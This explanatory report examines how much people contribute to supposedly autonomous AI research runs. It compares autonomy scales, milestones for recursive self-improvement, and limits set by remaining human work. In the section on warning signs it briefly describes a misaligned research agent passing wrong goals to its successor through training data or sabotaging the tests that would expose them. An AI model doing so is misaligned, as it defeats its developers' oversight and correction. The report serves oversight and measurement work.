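# Human involvement in "autonomous" AI research runs

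## Research runs, human inputs and warning milestones

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop AI, including proposing changes to a model, writing the code that tests them, running the experiments and interpreting the results. The companies that build the most capable models already hand much of this work to AI. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, gives a figure of 5.7 for November. These figures measure how long the AI ran, counting eight hours as a workday, and not how much research it produced. A Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), nevertheless described the August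 figure as days of "research output".

Companies and researchers often describe AI research runs as autonomous, but people still take part in them. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of its AI research that the company measured. A company that only wants a faster training method need not care whether a person or an AI thought of it, but the difference matters a great deal to a government that wants to know whether AI could soon drive its own development.

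### Agents, scaffolding and the course of a run

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called scaffolding, that lets it act on what it writes. When the model writes a command to start a program, the scaffolding starts the program and returns the output to the model as new text. The model then writes another command, and the exchange can go on for hours or days. Scaffolding also provides memory, usually as notes and files that the model can reread once the earlier text has grown too long for it to process. It may set a workflow, for example by dividing the work among several agents, and it may run checks, such as a test that rejects broken code. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how such agents can read and change files, write and revise code, call other programs and run analyses.

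A research run is one continuous piece of research by one or more agents, from the instruction that starts it to the result they return. In an ordinary but invented example from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, a researcher wonders whether a small language model learns better when its training texts are ordered from easiest to hardest. The researcher writes an instruction with the question, the dataset, the existing training code, a limit of 200 hours on one AI chip, and the measure of success, which is the model's error on texts held back from training.

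The agent reads the instruction and the code. It proposes three ways to score the difficulty of a text, and adds a baseline in which the texts arrive in random order. It writes the sorting code and tries it on a tiny sample, which exposes a bug. Then it launches the training jobs. One runs out of memory and crashes, so the agent restarts it with smaller batches of text. When the jobs finish, one of the three orderings has a slightly lower error than the baseline. Training the same model twice gives different errors because each training starts from different random numbers, so the agent repeats the best ordering and the baseline several times and finds that the gap is larger than this noise. It writes a short report with a table of results, and the run ends.

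Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the report, try the method on a larger model, or drop the matter and ask something else. This repeated cycle of choosing a question, designing and running experiments, interpreting them and choosing the next question is the research loop. The people interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, described their own work similarly, as a feedback loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Forming a hypothesis took them little time and implementing it took a lot, but both were crucial. Agents could therefore do the most time-consuming work in a research project while people still formed the hypotheses, a brief step on which the rest depends.

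### The six phases of AI research, and where people enter

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to estimate which jobs automation might affect. Its entries are too broad to describe the work of an AI laboratory in much detail, so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks, grouped them into six phases and rated how far current AI automates each task. OpenAI then used the six phases to sort what its researchers ask agents to do. The table below gives each phase roughly as OpenAI words it, with the matching step of the training-order example and the points at which people commonly become involved.

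| Phase | What it covers | In the example | Where people commonly enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The researcher picks the question about ordering | Writing the task; selecting problems and branches |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The agent proposes three difficulty scores and a baseline | Writing the task, if it already fixes the method; hints |
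| Build | Code and datasets | The agent writes and debugs the sorting code | Building the scaffolding; steering |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | The agent launches the jobs and restarts one | Approving the use of compute; steering |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The agent compares the gap with the noise | Steering toward further checks; selecting results |
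| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The agent writes the report | Selecting what to report |

A human input is anything a person contributes to a run before, during or after it. Four kinds matter most.

The task specification gives the agents the question, the measure of success, the data, the baselines and the limits at the start of the run. It can be brief or detailed. The researcher in the example did not specify the difficulty scores, but could have listed them, and would then have done most of the design phase before the run began. The specification also determines whether the problem is outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score success automatically. For example, a program can measure error on held-back texts, but it has no such score for "Find out something interesting about training order".

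An intervention is any human input during a run, and steering is any intervention that changes what the agents do next. A hint is steering that supplies part of the solution or rules out a wrong path, as when the researcher remarks that sentence length is a poor guide to difficulty. An approval is a person's permission to proceed, for example to use another 100 hours of chip time. It adds nothing to the content of the research, but a run that stops to wait for one still needs a person.

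Selection is people's choice of which problems, branches or results to pursue, keep or report. It can happen before, during or long after a run, and the log of a successful run may not show it. If a researcher started ten runs on ten questions and wrote about only the one that worked, its log would look the same as if it had been the only run.

People also build the scaffolding, usually before the run and for many runs at once. Some of what looks like the agent's good judgment may come from the scaffolding. If the scaffolding in the example had required the agent to repeat every comparison several times, the check against noise would have been a programmer's idea.

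The "Run" phase in Epoch AI's list also includes keeping large computer clusters healthy and quickly recoverable. Every run relies on this work, but the record of a single run would not show it. The list describes research as people now do it. Epoch AI warns that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would miss them.

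OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still choose the priorities, pick the ideas and results worth following up, and make the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, but this measure can understate planning, because a decision may take one sentence and a program thousands of lines. Interventions are a more direct measure of human involvement. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports later OpenAI estimates that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without intervention in October, up from 13% in March. Even the tasks completed without intervention began with a researcher's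 request and ran on software that people had set up.

### Warning signs and milestones

The concern behind this counting is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human involvement. If each generation speeds up work on the next, years of progress might take months, which writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. Kahn reports that many safety experts fear this because it is unclear whether work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) would keep up with the other gains. Pistillo and colleagues describe how an agent with the wrong goals, if put to work on AI research, could pass those goals to its successor through the training data or sabotage the tests that would have exposed them. Anthropic has raised a similar possibility in its scenario of full self-improvement, in which rare faults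 become more frequent and less understood with each generation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

An automated AI researcher can also do safety research, as OpenAI points out, and might help solve alignment or build defenses against dangerous systems. But OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

The British Prime Minister's Office warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the world could be approaching a tipping point at which AI development involves "little or no human at all". Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global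 action* (2026). Removing people from the research loop would speed it up, but it would also remove those placed to notice when something has gone wrong.

If the effects arrive quickly, waiting for them to become obvious is a poor plan. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance. It also concludes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Some companies have since offered more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where computing power goes.

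A measurement alone is not enough to decide when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk, and notes that the companies it discusses had proposed no values at which their metrics would trigger limits. A milestone is meant to fill this gap. It is a defined achievement in research automation that should prompt a warning or a response, such as a report to a regulator, an outside inspection or a pause. To be useful, it must occur before the danger does, and outsiders must be able to tell whether it has occurred.

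Human input makes both conditions hard to meet. If a milestone requires a run with no human input, a company could truthfully deny having reached it long after its staff had stopped contributing anything of substance, because someone always writes the first instruction. If the milestone ignores human input, it might be triggered by a run in which people had all the ideas and agents only carried them out, and after a few such alarms people would ignore the warnings. Existing definitions tend to fall near the ends of this range. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks *under human direction*, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The British tipping point is at the other end, where hardly any people are involved. Most of the runs that companies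 report over the next year or two will probably fall somewhere between.

### Two "autonomous" runs

Two hypothetical runs show how much human input can vary between runs described as autonomous. In the first, a researcher asks the agents in a single sentence to find a way to train a model with less computing power. In the second, a researcher gives the agents a forty-page plan for doing this, reads their log every morning and sends back corrections. In both runs, the agents write all the code, launch all the experiments and draft the final report, and after nine days they return a method that saves 8% of the computing power. Either company could announce that its AI had autonomously discovered a better training method without lying about what the agents did.

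The length of the instructions does not establish which run is the stronger sign that AI research could carry on by itself. Most readers would pick the one-sentence run, and they may be right. But a team of engineers might have spent a year building the scaffolding behind that sentence and stocked it with a library of promising training tricks, and someone might have started sixty such runs and announced the only one that worked. Without the year of engineering and the sixty attempts, the one-sentence run might have produced nothing. In the other run, thirty-five of the plan's forty pages might have been house rules about file names and chip budgets, and most of the morning corrections might have amounted to "fine, go on". That run might have reached the same result without the rules or the messages.

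To judge how much a run depended on people, it helps to ask what would have happened without their input, whether the agents could have supplied it themselves, and how often people would have to supply it again. A count of words or messages is a poor guide. Scaffolding written once may serve a thousand runs, though it may need rebuilding when the problems change, whereas a correction that every run needs every morning requires more people as the number of runs grows.

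The worry about automated research is that it could become self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps making progress, cycle after cycle, without human researchers or, in a weaker sense, with a fixed number of them while the agents' work grows. A single successful run is at most evidence about one cycle. To conclude from it that the research could continue without people, one has to assume that people contributed nothing that was both necessary and beyond the agents' reach. Each of the four kinds of human input gives a different reason to doubt that assumption, so we need to ask which of them weaken the inference and by how much.

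## Autonomy: scales and definitions for research systems

A company that calls a run autonomous may mean that nobody intervened in it, that nobody needed to, or that nobody was allowed to. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and only the claim that nobody needed to intervene is about what the agents can do.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

A complete log of a run shows whether anyone intervened. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, reports a session in which agents ran experiments on several machines for over 20 hours without human intervention. Before such a session, the researcher supplies the question, the software, the data and any earlier results, answers the agent's questions about scope, and approves its plan. Zimmer and colleagues also treat regular human review as a normal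 part of the work, and warn that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long. The lack of intervention over 20 hours may therefore mean that the agents were doing well or that nobody checked on them.

Whether anybody needed to intervene is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A run that reached a good result with no intervention needed none, but the agents might manage this in only one run out of ten. A claim about capability has to include how often the agents would succeed in future runs on similar tasks if people left them alone. To support it, a company needs a standard of success set in advance, a count of the failures, and preferably some runs with help for comparison. Interventions also do not prove that a run needed help, since a researcher may have intervened many times only by writing "fine, go on" every morning.

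The developer decides how much an agent is permitted to do without human involvement. With the same model and tools, a developer can build an agent that stops before every experiment or one that accepts no messages.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which concerns whether the agent needs help. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, which concerns whether the agent is permitted to work alone. Pistillo and colleagues count the transfer of AI research to AI as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions.

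All three meanings cover only interventions during a run. A claim of autonomy in any of these senses could still be true if people had written a forty-page plan, spent a year working on the scaffolding, and discarded fifty-nine failed runs without reporting them.

### Four scales

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (February 2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues proposed a scale for AI autonomy in mathematics, alongside results from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. They argue that few people can judge whether a new theorem matters, so exaggerated claims spread easily, and that both AI companies and mathematicians gain attention by overstating the AI's part. They borrowed the idea of standard levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles and sorted results into three levels. At level H, primarily human, people produced the core mathematics and the AI's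 part was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the human author could have supplied. At level C, collaboration, people and AI each contributed in an essential way. At level A, essentially autonomous, the AI produced the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention", although people remain responsible for the final paper.

A result's level depends heavily on how the word "essential" is interpreted. Feng and colleagues gave an A to a paper on constants known as eigenweights, although people had posed its questions and written it up. They also gave an A to answers to several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although people had corrected minor inaccuracies. Work stays at H if a mathematician finds the key idea while talking to an AI that contributes no mathematics of its own, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. The levels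 therefore reflect who produced the core content, even if someone else was indispensable. At C, the human author may have been indispensable or may simply have reached a step before the AI did.

A separate axis grades the significance of the result from 0 to 4: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publication grade, major advance and landmark breakthrough. The eigenweights paper is A2, and the Erdős answers are A0 or A1. Grading the two separately prevents anyone from presenting an AI's unaided solution to an exercise as a breakthrough. No result in the paper scored above 2, but AI mathematics has advanced since. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A result like that belongs near the top of the significance axis, but neither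 its importance nor the number of agents determines whether it deserves an A for autonomy.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) offers a six-level scale for science in general, based on how much people intervene in the scientific process.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or conversions that people request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
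| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analyzing data | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Combines several tasks, and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research program and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyzes them and updates a model, within a predefined question and range of experiments | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits |
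| 4: Research-program autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and carries out long research programs | Do not intervene in the process of discovery |

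King helped build Adam, a laboratory robot from the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and physically performed experiments to test them, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. Adam fits Level 3, although it worked only in one narrow and highly structured field. A present-day chatbot covers far more biology, but if it only answers questions, it is at Level 0 or 1. King therefore wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, significance and risk, and notes that a Level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work.

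The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has five levels, which it names after the role left to the user:

- L1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- L2, collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and acts over long periods but asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
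- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, such as a missing password, or needs consent for a consequential action.
- L5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

The essay illustrates all five levels with the same agent, tools and request, to show that the level can change while the agent's abilities stay the same.

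Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed systems that automate AI research and asked what an outside reviewer could verify about them. They describe autonomy on five axes:

- Initiative: who selects the problem or the next action.
- Judgment: who decides whether a result is new and valid and whether the evidence is sufficient.
- Execution: whether the system runs tools and experiments without approval at each step.
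- Iteration: whether it revises its hypotheses in response to results.
- Accountability: whether the developers disclose the logs, the prompts, the human interventions and the seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

Accountability differs from the other four because publishing a log affects only whether outsiders can check them, not what happened in the run.

Ding and colleagues derive six levels from the axes. L0 is assistance. At L1 the model can search and write code while a person directs the work, at L2 it completes one bounded stage of research alone, and at L3 it links several stages, from idea to report. At L4 its results feed back into its next step. They divide L4 by what the feedback achieves. In a mechanical loop, the system runs again or adjusts itself in response to an internal score. In a validated loop, it revises a scientific hypothesis in response to an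 outside check, such as a physical measurement. L5 is open-ended research, which they treat as an aspiration and assign to no existing system.

### One run, four verdicts

In a hypothetical run, a researcher asks a team of agents to reduce a language model's memory use on long documents by a quarter without losing accuracy on a given test. The researcher supplies the code and restricts the agents to changing how the model stores what it has read. Over six days the agents devise eleven methods, drop most of them after they score poorly, and combine two into one that meets the target. They stop once to request more computing time, and the researcher clicks "approve". Their software accepts no other messages from people. Afterwards the researcher corrects a wrong number in the report, and the company publishes it with the code but without the logs.

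The table stretches the mathematics scale to cover engineering and shows where the run would fall on each.

| Scale | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A, the highest of three | The agents produced the core content, and the correction was minor |
| King | 3, on a scale from 0 to 5 | A person chose the question and the range of permitted changes |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | L4 of five | The agents must stop for consent to a consequential step |
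| Ding and colleagues | L4, mechanical, on a scale from 0 to 5 | Results shape the next experiment, but only through a test score |

The results on the five axes are more mixed. The researcher chose the problem and the agents chose each next action, so they shared the initiative. They also shared the judgment, because methods were eliminated by test score during the run and the researcher accepted the final result. The agents handled execution and iteration. Accountability was weak, because outsiders cannot confirm from the published code that the researcher clicked only once.

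Changing one fact about the run can change its rating on some scales but not others. If the company removes the approval button, the run rises to L5 on the user-role scale and keeps its ratings on the other three. If instead the software accepts advice, and on the third day the researcher sends the idea that makes the method work, the run falls from A to C, and from L4 to L3 on the user-role scale. It keeps its L4 on Ding and colleagues' scale because its result still feeds into the next experiment. If the researcher asks only for cheaper models and the agents decide to work on memory, the run could reach King's Level 4, but it would still be an A and its user would still be an approver.

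Researchers disagree in much the same way about real systems. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, generates machine learning ideas, tests them and writes papers about the results. Ding and colleagues code it as L4, with a mechanical loop. The survey *AutoResearch AI*, whose own scale runs from L0 to L4, lists it at L2 because people still have to judge whether its output is valid, new and reproducible. Linking more stages of research together is not enough to earn a higher level on that scale. Although the labels alone don't show it, the two ratings are compatible, since the first describes how experiments lead to further experiments and the second describes who checks the results.

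### Who poses the question at the top level

The top levels also differ in what they leave to people, above all in who may pose the research question. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web search, contains a five-level scale in which an L4 system plans and carries out work within objectives that people define, and an L5 system also identifies the objectives. Lassiter and Bent treat forming objectives as part of goal-directed behavior, a dimension they keep separate from autonomy, so on their account an agent could be fully autonomous while pursuing someone else's question.

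| Scale | Top level | May a person pose the question? | What else people may do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A | Yes | Correct minor inaccuracies, write the paper |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | L5 | Yes; the user, a person or another AI, makes the request | Read logs, press the off-switch |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 4 | Yes, with a research plan | Steer and audit |
| Epoch AI | 5 | Not specified; the scale rates each task separately | Have "little or no" involvement |
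| King | 5 | Not needed; the system can identify problems itself | Stay out of the process of discovery |
| *AutoResearch AI* | L4 | Not needed; the system formulates problems | Oversee the research through institutions, audit it afterwards |
| *ZGCM-1* | L5 | Not needed; the system identifies objectives | Give occasional, but not routine, direction |

The table omits Ding and colleagues' scale because they leave L5 largely undefined. At L4, the highest level they use, people may still choose the topic.

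A company could therefore reach the top of several published scales with agents that have never chosen a research question. That may be harmless in a scale for mathematics papers, but it matters more for research that is supposed to continue by itself, because somebody or something has to choose the next question in every cycle.

### One ladder or several axes

King favors a single scale, arguing that several overlapping systems of stages make progress hard to describe. A single number is also easier for the public to follow and for a regulator to write into a rule. Feng and colleagues use two axes but keep each one coarse to limit disputes over borderline cases.

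A single scale of autonomy works well if a system at one level can also do everything at the level below, but AI research does not seem to be like that. For *ZGCM-1*, nine of the project's main contributors rated how autonomously AI handled eleven categories of their own work, giving 99 ratings. Running experiments and deploying the model reached L4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was generally rated L2 and never above L3. These ratings are the contributors' impressions of their own project, not measurements. An average of L3 would have described neither kind of work, and *ZGCM-1* concludes that autonomy is better stated for each task.

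Ding and colleagues code nine systems as L4 in their survey, but only one has a validated loop. That system is CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 in which a physical measurement determines the next experiment. Their table also records that people could intervene in CAMEO's work at every step. CAMEO's high level reflects the way its results feed back, so an L4 rating does not imply that people were absent.

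Averages across a whole company can similarly hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic has used Epoch AI's ratings from 0 to 5. At 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At 4, AI "leads" and completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 more than 90% of its AI research work was rated 3 or above, and that the share Claude leads had grown from less than 1% in February to 26%. If a company had twenty equally large lines of research, and agents led every task in one line and none in the others, it would report a share of 5%. A company where agents led one task in twenty in every line would report the same share, but only the first would have a research loop in which no person leads any step. Pistillo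 and colleagues therefore propose that companies report a level for each category of task and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

There is also some evidence that people find it hard to assign a single autonomy level to a system. After one coder had labeled the systems in their survey, Ding and colleagues had a second coder label a random ten of them without seeing the first set of labels. The two agreed on which materials the developers had released in 90% of cases, but on the autonomy level in only 50%. With only ten systems, that gap amounts to four systems. The second coder also read only abstracts, while the first had read the full papers, so missing information may explain some of the disagreement. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because abstracts rarely mention released materials either, and the coders mostly agreed about those. Ding and colleagues therefore treat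 their autonomy levels as coarse labels.

Coders might still disagree if autonomy were scored on separate axes, but readers could at least see what the disagreement was about. For example, two coders might readily agree on whether a system asked for approval before each experiment but disagree about who judged the evidence sufficient. For a warning about self-sustaining research, a profile of who chose the question, who judged the results and who could have been absent is more useful than a single level on a scale. A regulator who still wants one number can set a minimum on each axis and count how many systems meet all of them.

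### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a decision its developers make, separate from what the agent can do. This is clearly right about permission, since a capable agent that must consult its user before every action operates at a low level of autonomy, and a weak one can work unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. The essay also notes that more human involvement does not always improve the result, because people may introduce errors into work too complex for them to follow.

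The distinction matters for companies' safety rules, several of which set a threshold at an agent's ability to complete some dangerous task autonomously. Suppose, as in the essay, that one agent can earn money entirely alone and another can do so once a person has clicked "approve". If a company counts only the first as autonomous, it will rate the second as safer, although the click adds almost nothing and the risks are similar. The company could keep all its agents below the threshold by leaving an approval button in software that no longer needs one.

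A warning sign based on design alone would be easy to avoid, and it would miss agents that could work without people but are not yet permitted to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy by what an agent's developers intend, but in effect concedes that measuring it has to involve ability. It proposes an "assisted evaluation", which looks for the least human involvement that lets an agent reach a chosen success rate. Suppose the required rate is 70%. Evaluators first run the agent alone, and it succeeds on 55% of the tasks. With a person who only grants or refuses approvals, it reaches 58%. When the person also gives advice at the agent's request, it reaches 74%, so the agent receives L3, the consultant level. If it had reached 70% alone, it would have received L5, whatever its developers had designed it to do.

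This comes closer than any of the four scales to testing whether people needed to intervene. Its drawbacks are that an agent may have to repeat every task up to five times and that its levels still mix two kinds of need. An agent that fails alone because it has no password, then succeeds once a person types one in, gets L4 even if it needed no other help. The company could fix this quickly by giving the agent an account. If an agent instead fails until somebody tells it which experiment to try, the company has to improve the agent or its scaffolding, or keep employing the person.

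## Self-sustaining research and the limits set by remaining human work

Suppose an AI company with 100 researchers and 1,000 agents sends all the researchers home for a year. If the agents are still improving the company's models in the last month, its research is self-sustaining in the strict sense. In the weak sense, the 100 researchers may stay, but the company hires no more as the number of agents grows, perhaps to 100,000. In both cases, technicians can still replace broken chips and factories can still make new ones, because the definition covers only the people who do the research.

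### Published definitions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This is close to the strict sense but covers only one generation, so a system could meet the definition even if its successor could not do the same.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead asks what a company would lose without its people. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary. She also names three milestones for any field of work:

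- Adequacy: the AIs can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the people.
- Supremacy: progress would speed up if the people left.

Adequacy is the closest to the strict sense, and neither sets a minimum speed. Cotra thought that agents had not reached adequacy in AI research and that the work would probably stop within weeks without people, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that they had reached it. She expects the moment they do to be hard to notice, because no company would bother to hand its research to AIs that could barely manage it.

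AI can reach parity with human researchers before it fully automates research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. A company that makes 10 units of progress a year with both, 4 with AI alone and 3 with people alone would choose to keep the AI, but firing the people would still reduce its progress by 60%.

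The research organization Forethought uses a much stricter definition of fully automated research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Under this definition, a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the thinking time per researcher, though research could sustain itself with far less. Forethought then models a loop without human labor, in which better AI supplies more research labor and that labor produces better AI.

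In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, Cotra and Lee debate the broader idea of "self-sufficient AI", which could keep increasing its own population if every human died. It would have to run the power stations and chip factories as well as the research.

The weak sense is closest to a scenario in which AI does most of the development work while people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading there and suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

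### What a single run can support

When a company reports an impressive run, the step from the run to self-sustaining research depends on five premises:

1. The system could have written the task specification itself.
2. The run did not need the interventions that people made.
3. The system could have selected the problems, branches and results that people selected.
4. The scaffolding will serve later cycles, or AI could build its replacement.
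5. The output of the run feeds the next cycle of research.

If all five are true and stay true in later cycles, research would continue without human researchers. If one is false, the loop stops at the step that needs the missing input. The weak sense requires less, because people may keep supplying an input as long as the total they supply does not grow with the agents' work.

A single run gives its best evidence about whether human interventions were needed. If the run succeeded without any, it didn't need them. Otherwise, the company can repeat the run without interventions to see whether it succeeds.

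A run's log is not enough to establish the other premises. A run that begins with a human-written task is not evidence that the agents would have thought of that task, although a run that begins with "find something worth improving" might show that they can find one. Agents can choose between branches within a run, but the choice between runs is made outside any of them. To show that its scaffolding is reusable, a company needs a second run on a different problem, and to show that the output is useful for further research, it needs a run that builds on the first one's result.

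An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates the difference. Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.

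The agents designed every experiment, and Anthropic says people's only meaningful role was setting the direction, which is good evidence for the premise about interventions. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude could have specified the task. The rubric probably also made it easier for the agents to choose among their methods, because they could rank them by score. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so it is weak evidence that the agents' output could help develop the next Claude.

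Even a run that supported all five premises would support them for only one cycle. If agents have a 90% chance of completing each cycle without help, and the outcomes are independent, they have about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row. At 99% per cycle, the chance is about 90%. A failed cycle doesn't have to end the research if the agents notice the failure and try something else, so their ability to recover matters as much as their success rate. A report on one successful run usually contains little information about recovery.

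Withdrawing the researchers from a small project for several cycles would be a more direct test. It would test all five premises at once and account for any human contribution that nobody had thought to record. The company would risk wasting the computing power, and a failure would not by itself show which input was missing.

### How leftover human work limits speed

Research can also speed up a great deal while people still do part of it. For example, a research cycle might take ten days, one of which people spend choosing the question and judging the results. If agents do the other nine days' work 20 times as fast, that work takes 0.45 days. The whole cycle then takes 1.45 days and is about 6.9 times as fast as before.

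In general, if people keep a share *h* of the original cycle's time and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As the agents get faster, the term (1 − *h*)/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/*h*. In the example *h* is 0.1, so the cycle can never become more than 10 times as fast, even if the agents finish their part instantly. This rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

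| Share of the original cycle that stays human | Speedup if AI does the rest 20 times as fast | Speedup if AI does the rest 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0% | 20 | 100 | None |

With a 10% human share, making the agents five times faster raises the speedup from 6.9 to 9.2. Halving the human share instead raises the speedup to 10.3. Once agents are fast, a company therefore gains more by removing small pieces of human work than by improving the agents further.

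The share *h* refers to the cycle before AI sped it up. Afterwards, the researchers' single day is 69% of a 1.45-day cycle, so someone who timed the new cycle might conclude that people did most of the research. Anthropic has already run into a similar problem, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

The formula assumes that people and agents take turns. If the researchers judge one experiment while the agents run the next, the delay shrinks. It also assumes that each cycle yields as much progress as before, an assumption central to a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario and set of forecasts published in 2025. Its authors imagined that running experiments took half of researchers' time, and that an AI was far better than people at choosing experiments but no faster at running them. The formula caps the speedup in this case at 2, but they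 pointed out that progress could more than double if the experiments were much better chosen.

Steve Newman (2025) disagreed in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, arguing that AI research consists of many different activities and that excellence in one cannot always make up for slowness in another. He also expected the ability to choose better experiments to emerge well after the ability to carry them out. The formula is still a good guide to how quickly cycles can follow one another, but it does not limit how much researchers learn from each.

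Computing power limits research separately from human work. An experiment that needs a week on the available chips takes a week whether a person or an AI designed it. Anthropic expects computing power to determine how fast research progresses once AI can build its own successors.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A company that runs many lines of research at once may run short of human attention. If each hour of an agent's work needs six minutes of a person's time, one person can keep at most ten agents going. That maximum assumes that the person does nothing else and that no two agents need help at the same moment.

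At this rate, 100 researchers can support 1,000 agents. If the company wants to run 10,000 agents without hiring anyone, each agent-hour can take only 36 seconds of a researcher's time, or 3.6 seconds with 100,000 agents. For research to be self-sustaining in the weak sense, the attention each agent needs has to fall as fast as the number of agents rises.

OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday gives a rough idea of how much human attention agents currently receive. If staff had done nothing but attend to agents, each agent-hour would have received about 19 minutes of attention. At November's ratio of 5.7, it would have received about 10.5 minutes. The true figures must be lower because researchers also do other things, and neither measures how much attention the agents needed.

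Spending also varies widely around the average. According to Kahn, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing power a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A few people seem comfortable directing many agents, while most use them more sparingly. Perhaps most researchers could supervise many more agents than they do, or the heaviest users may have work that needs less supervision.

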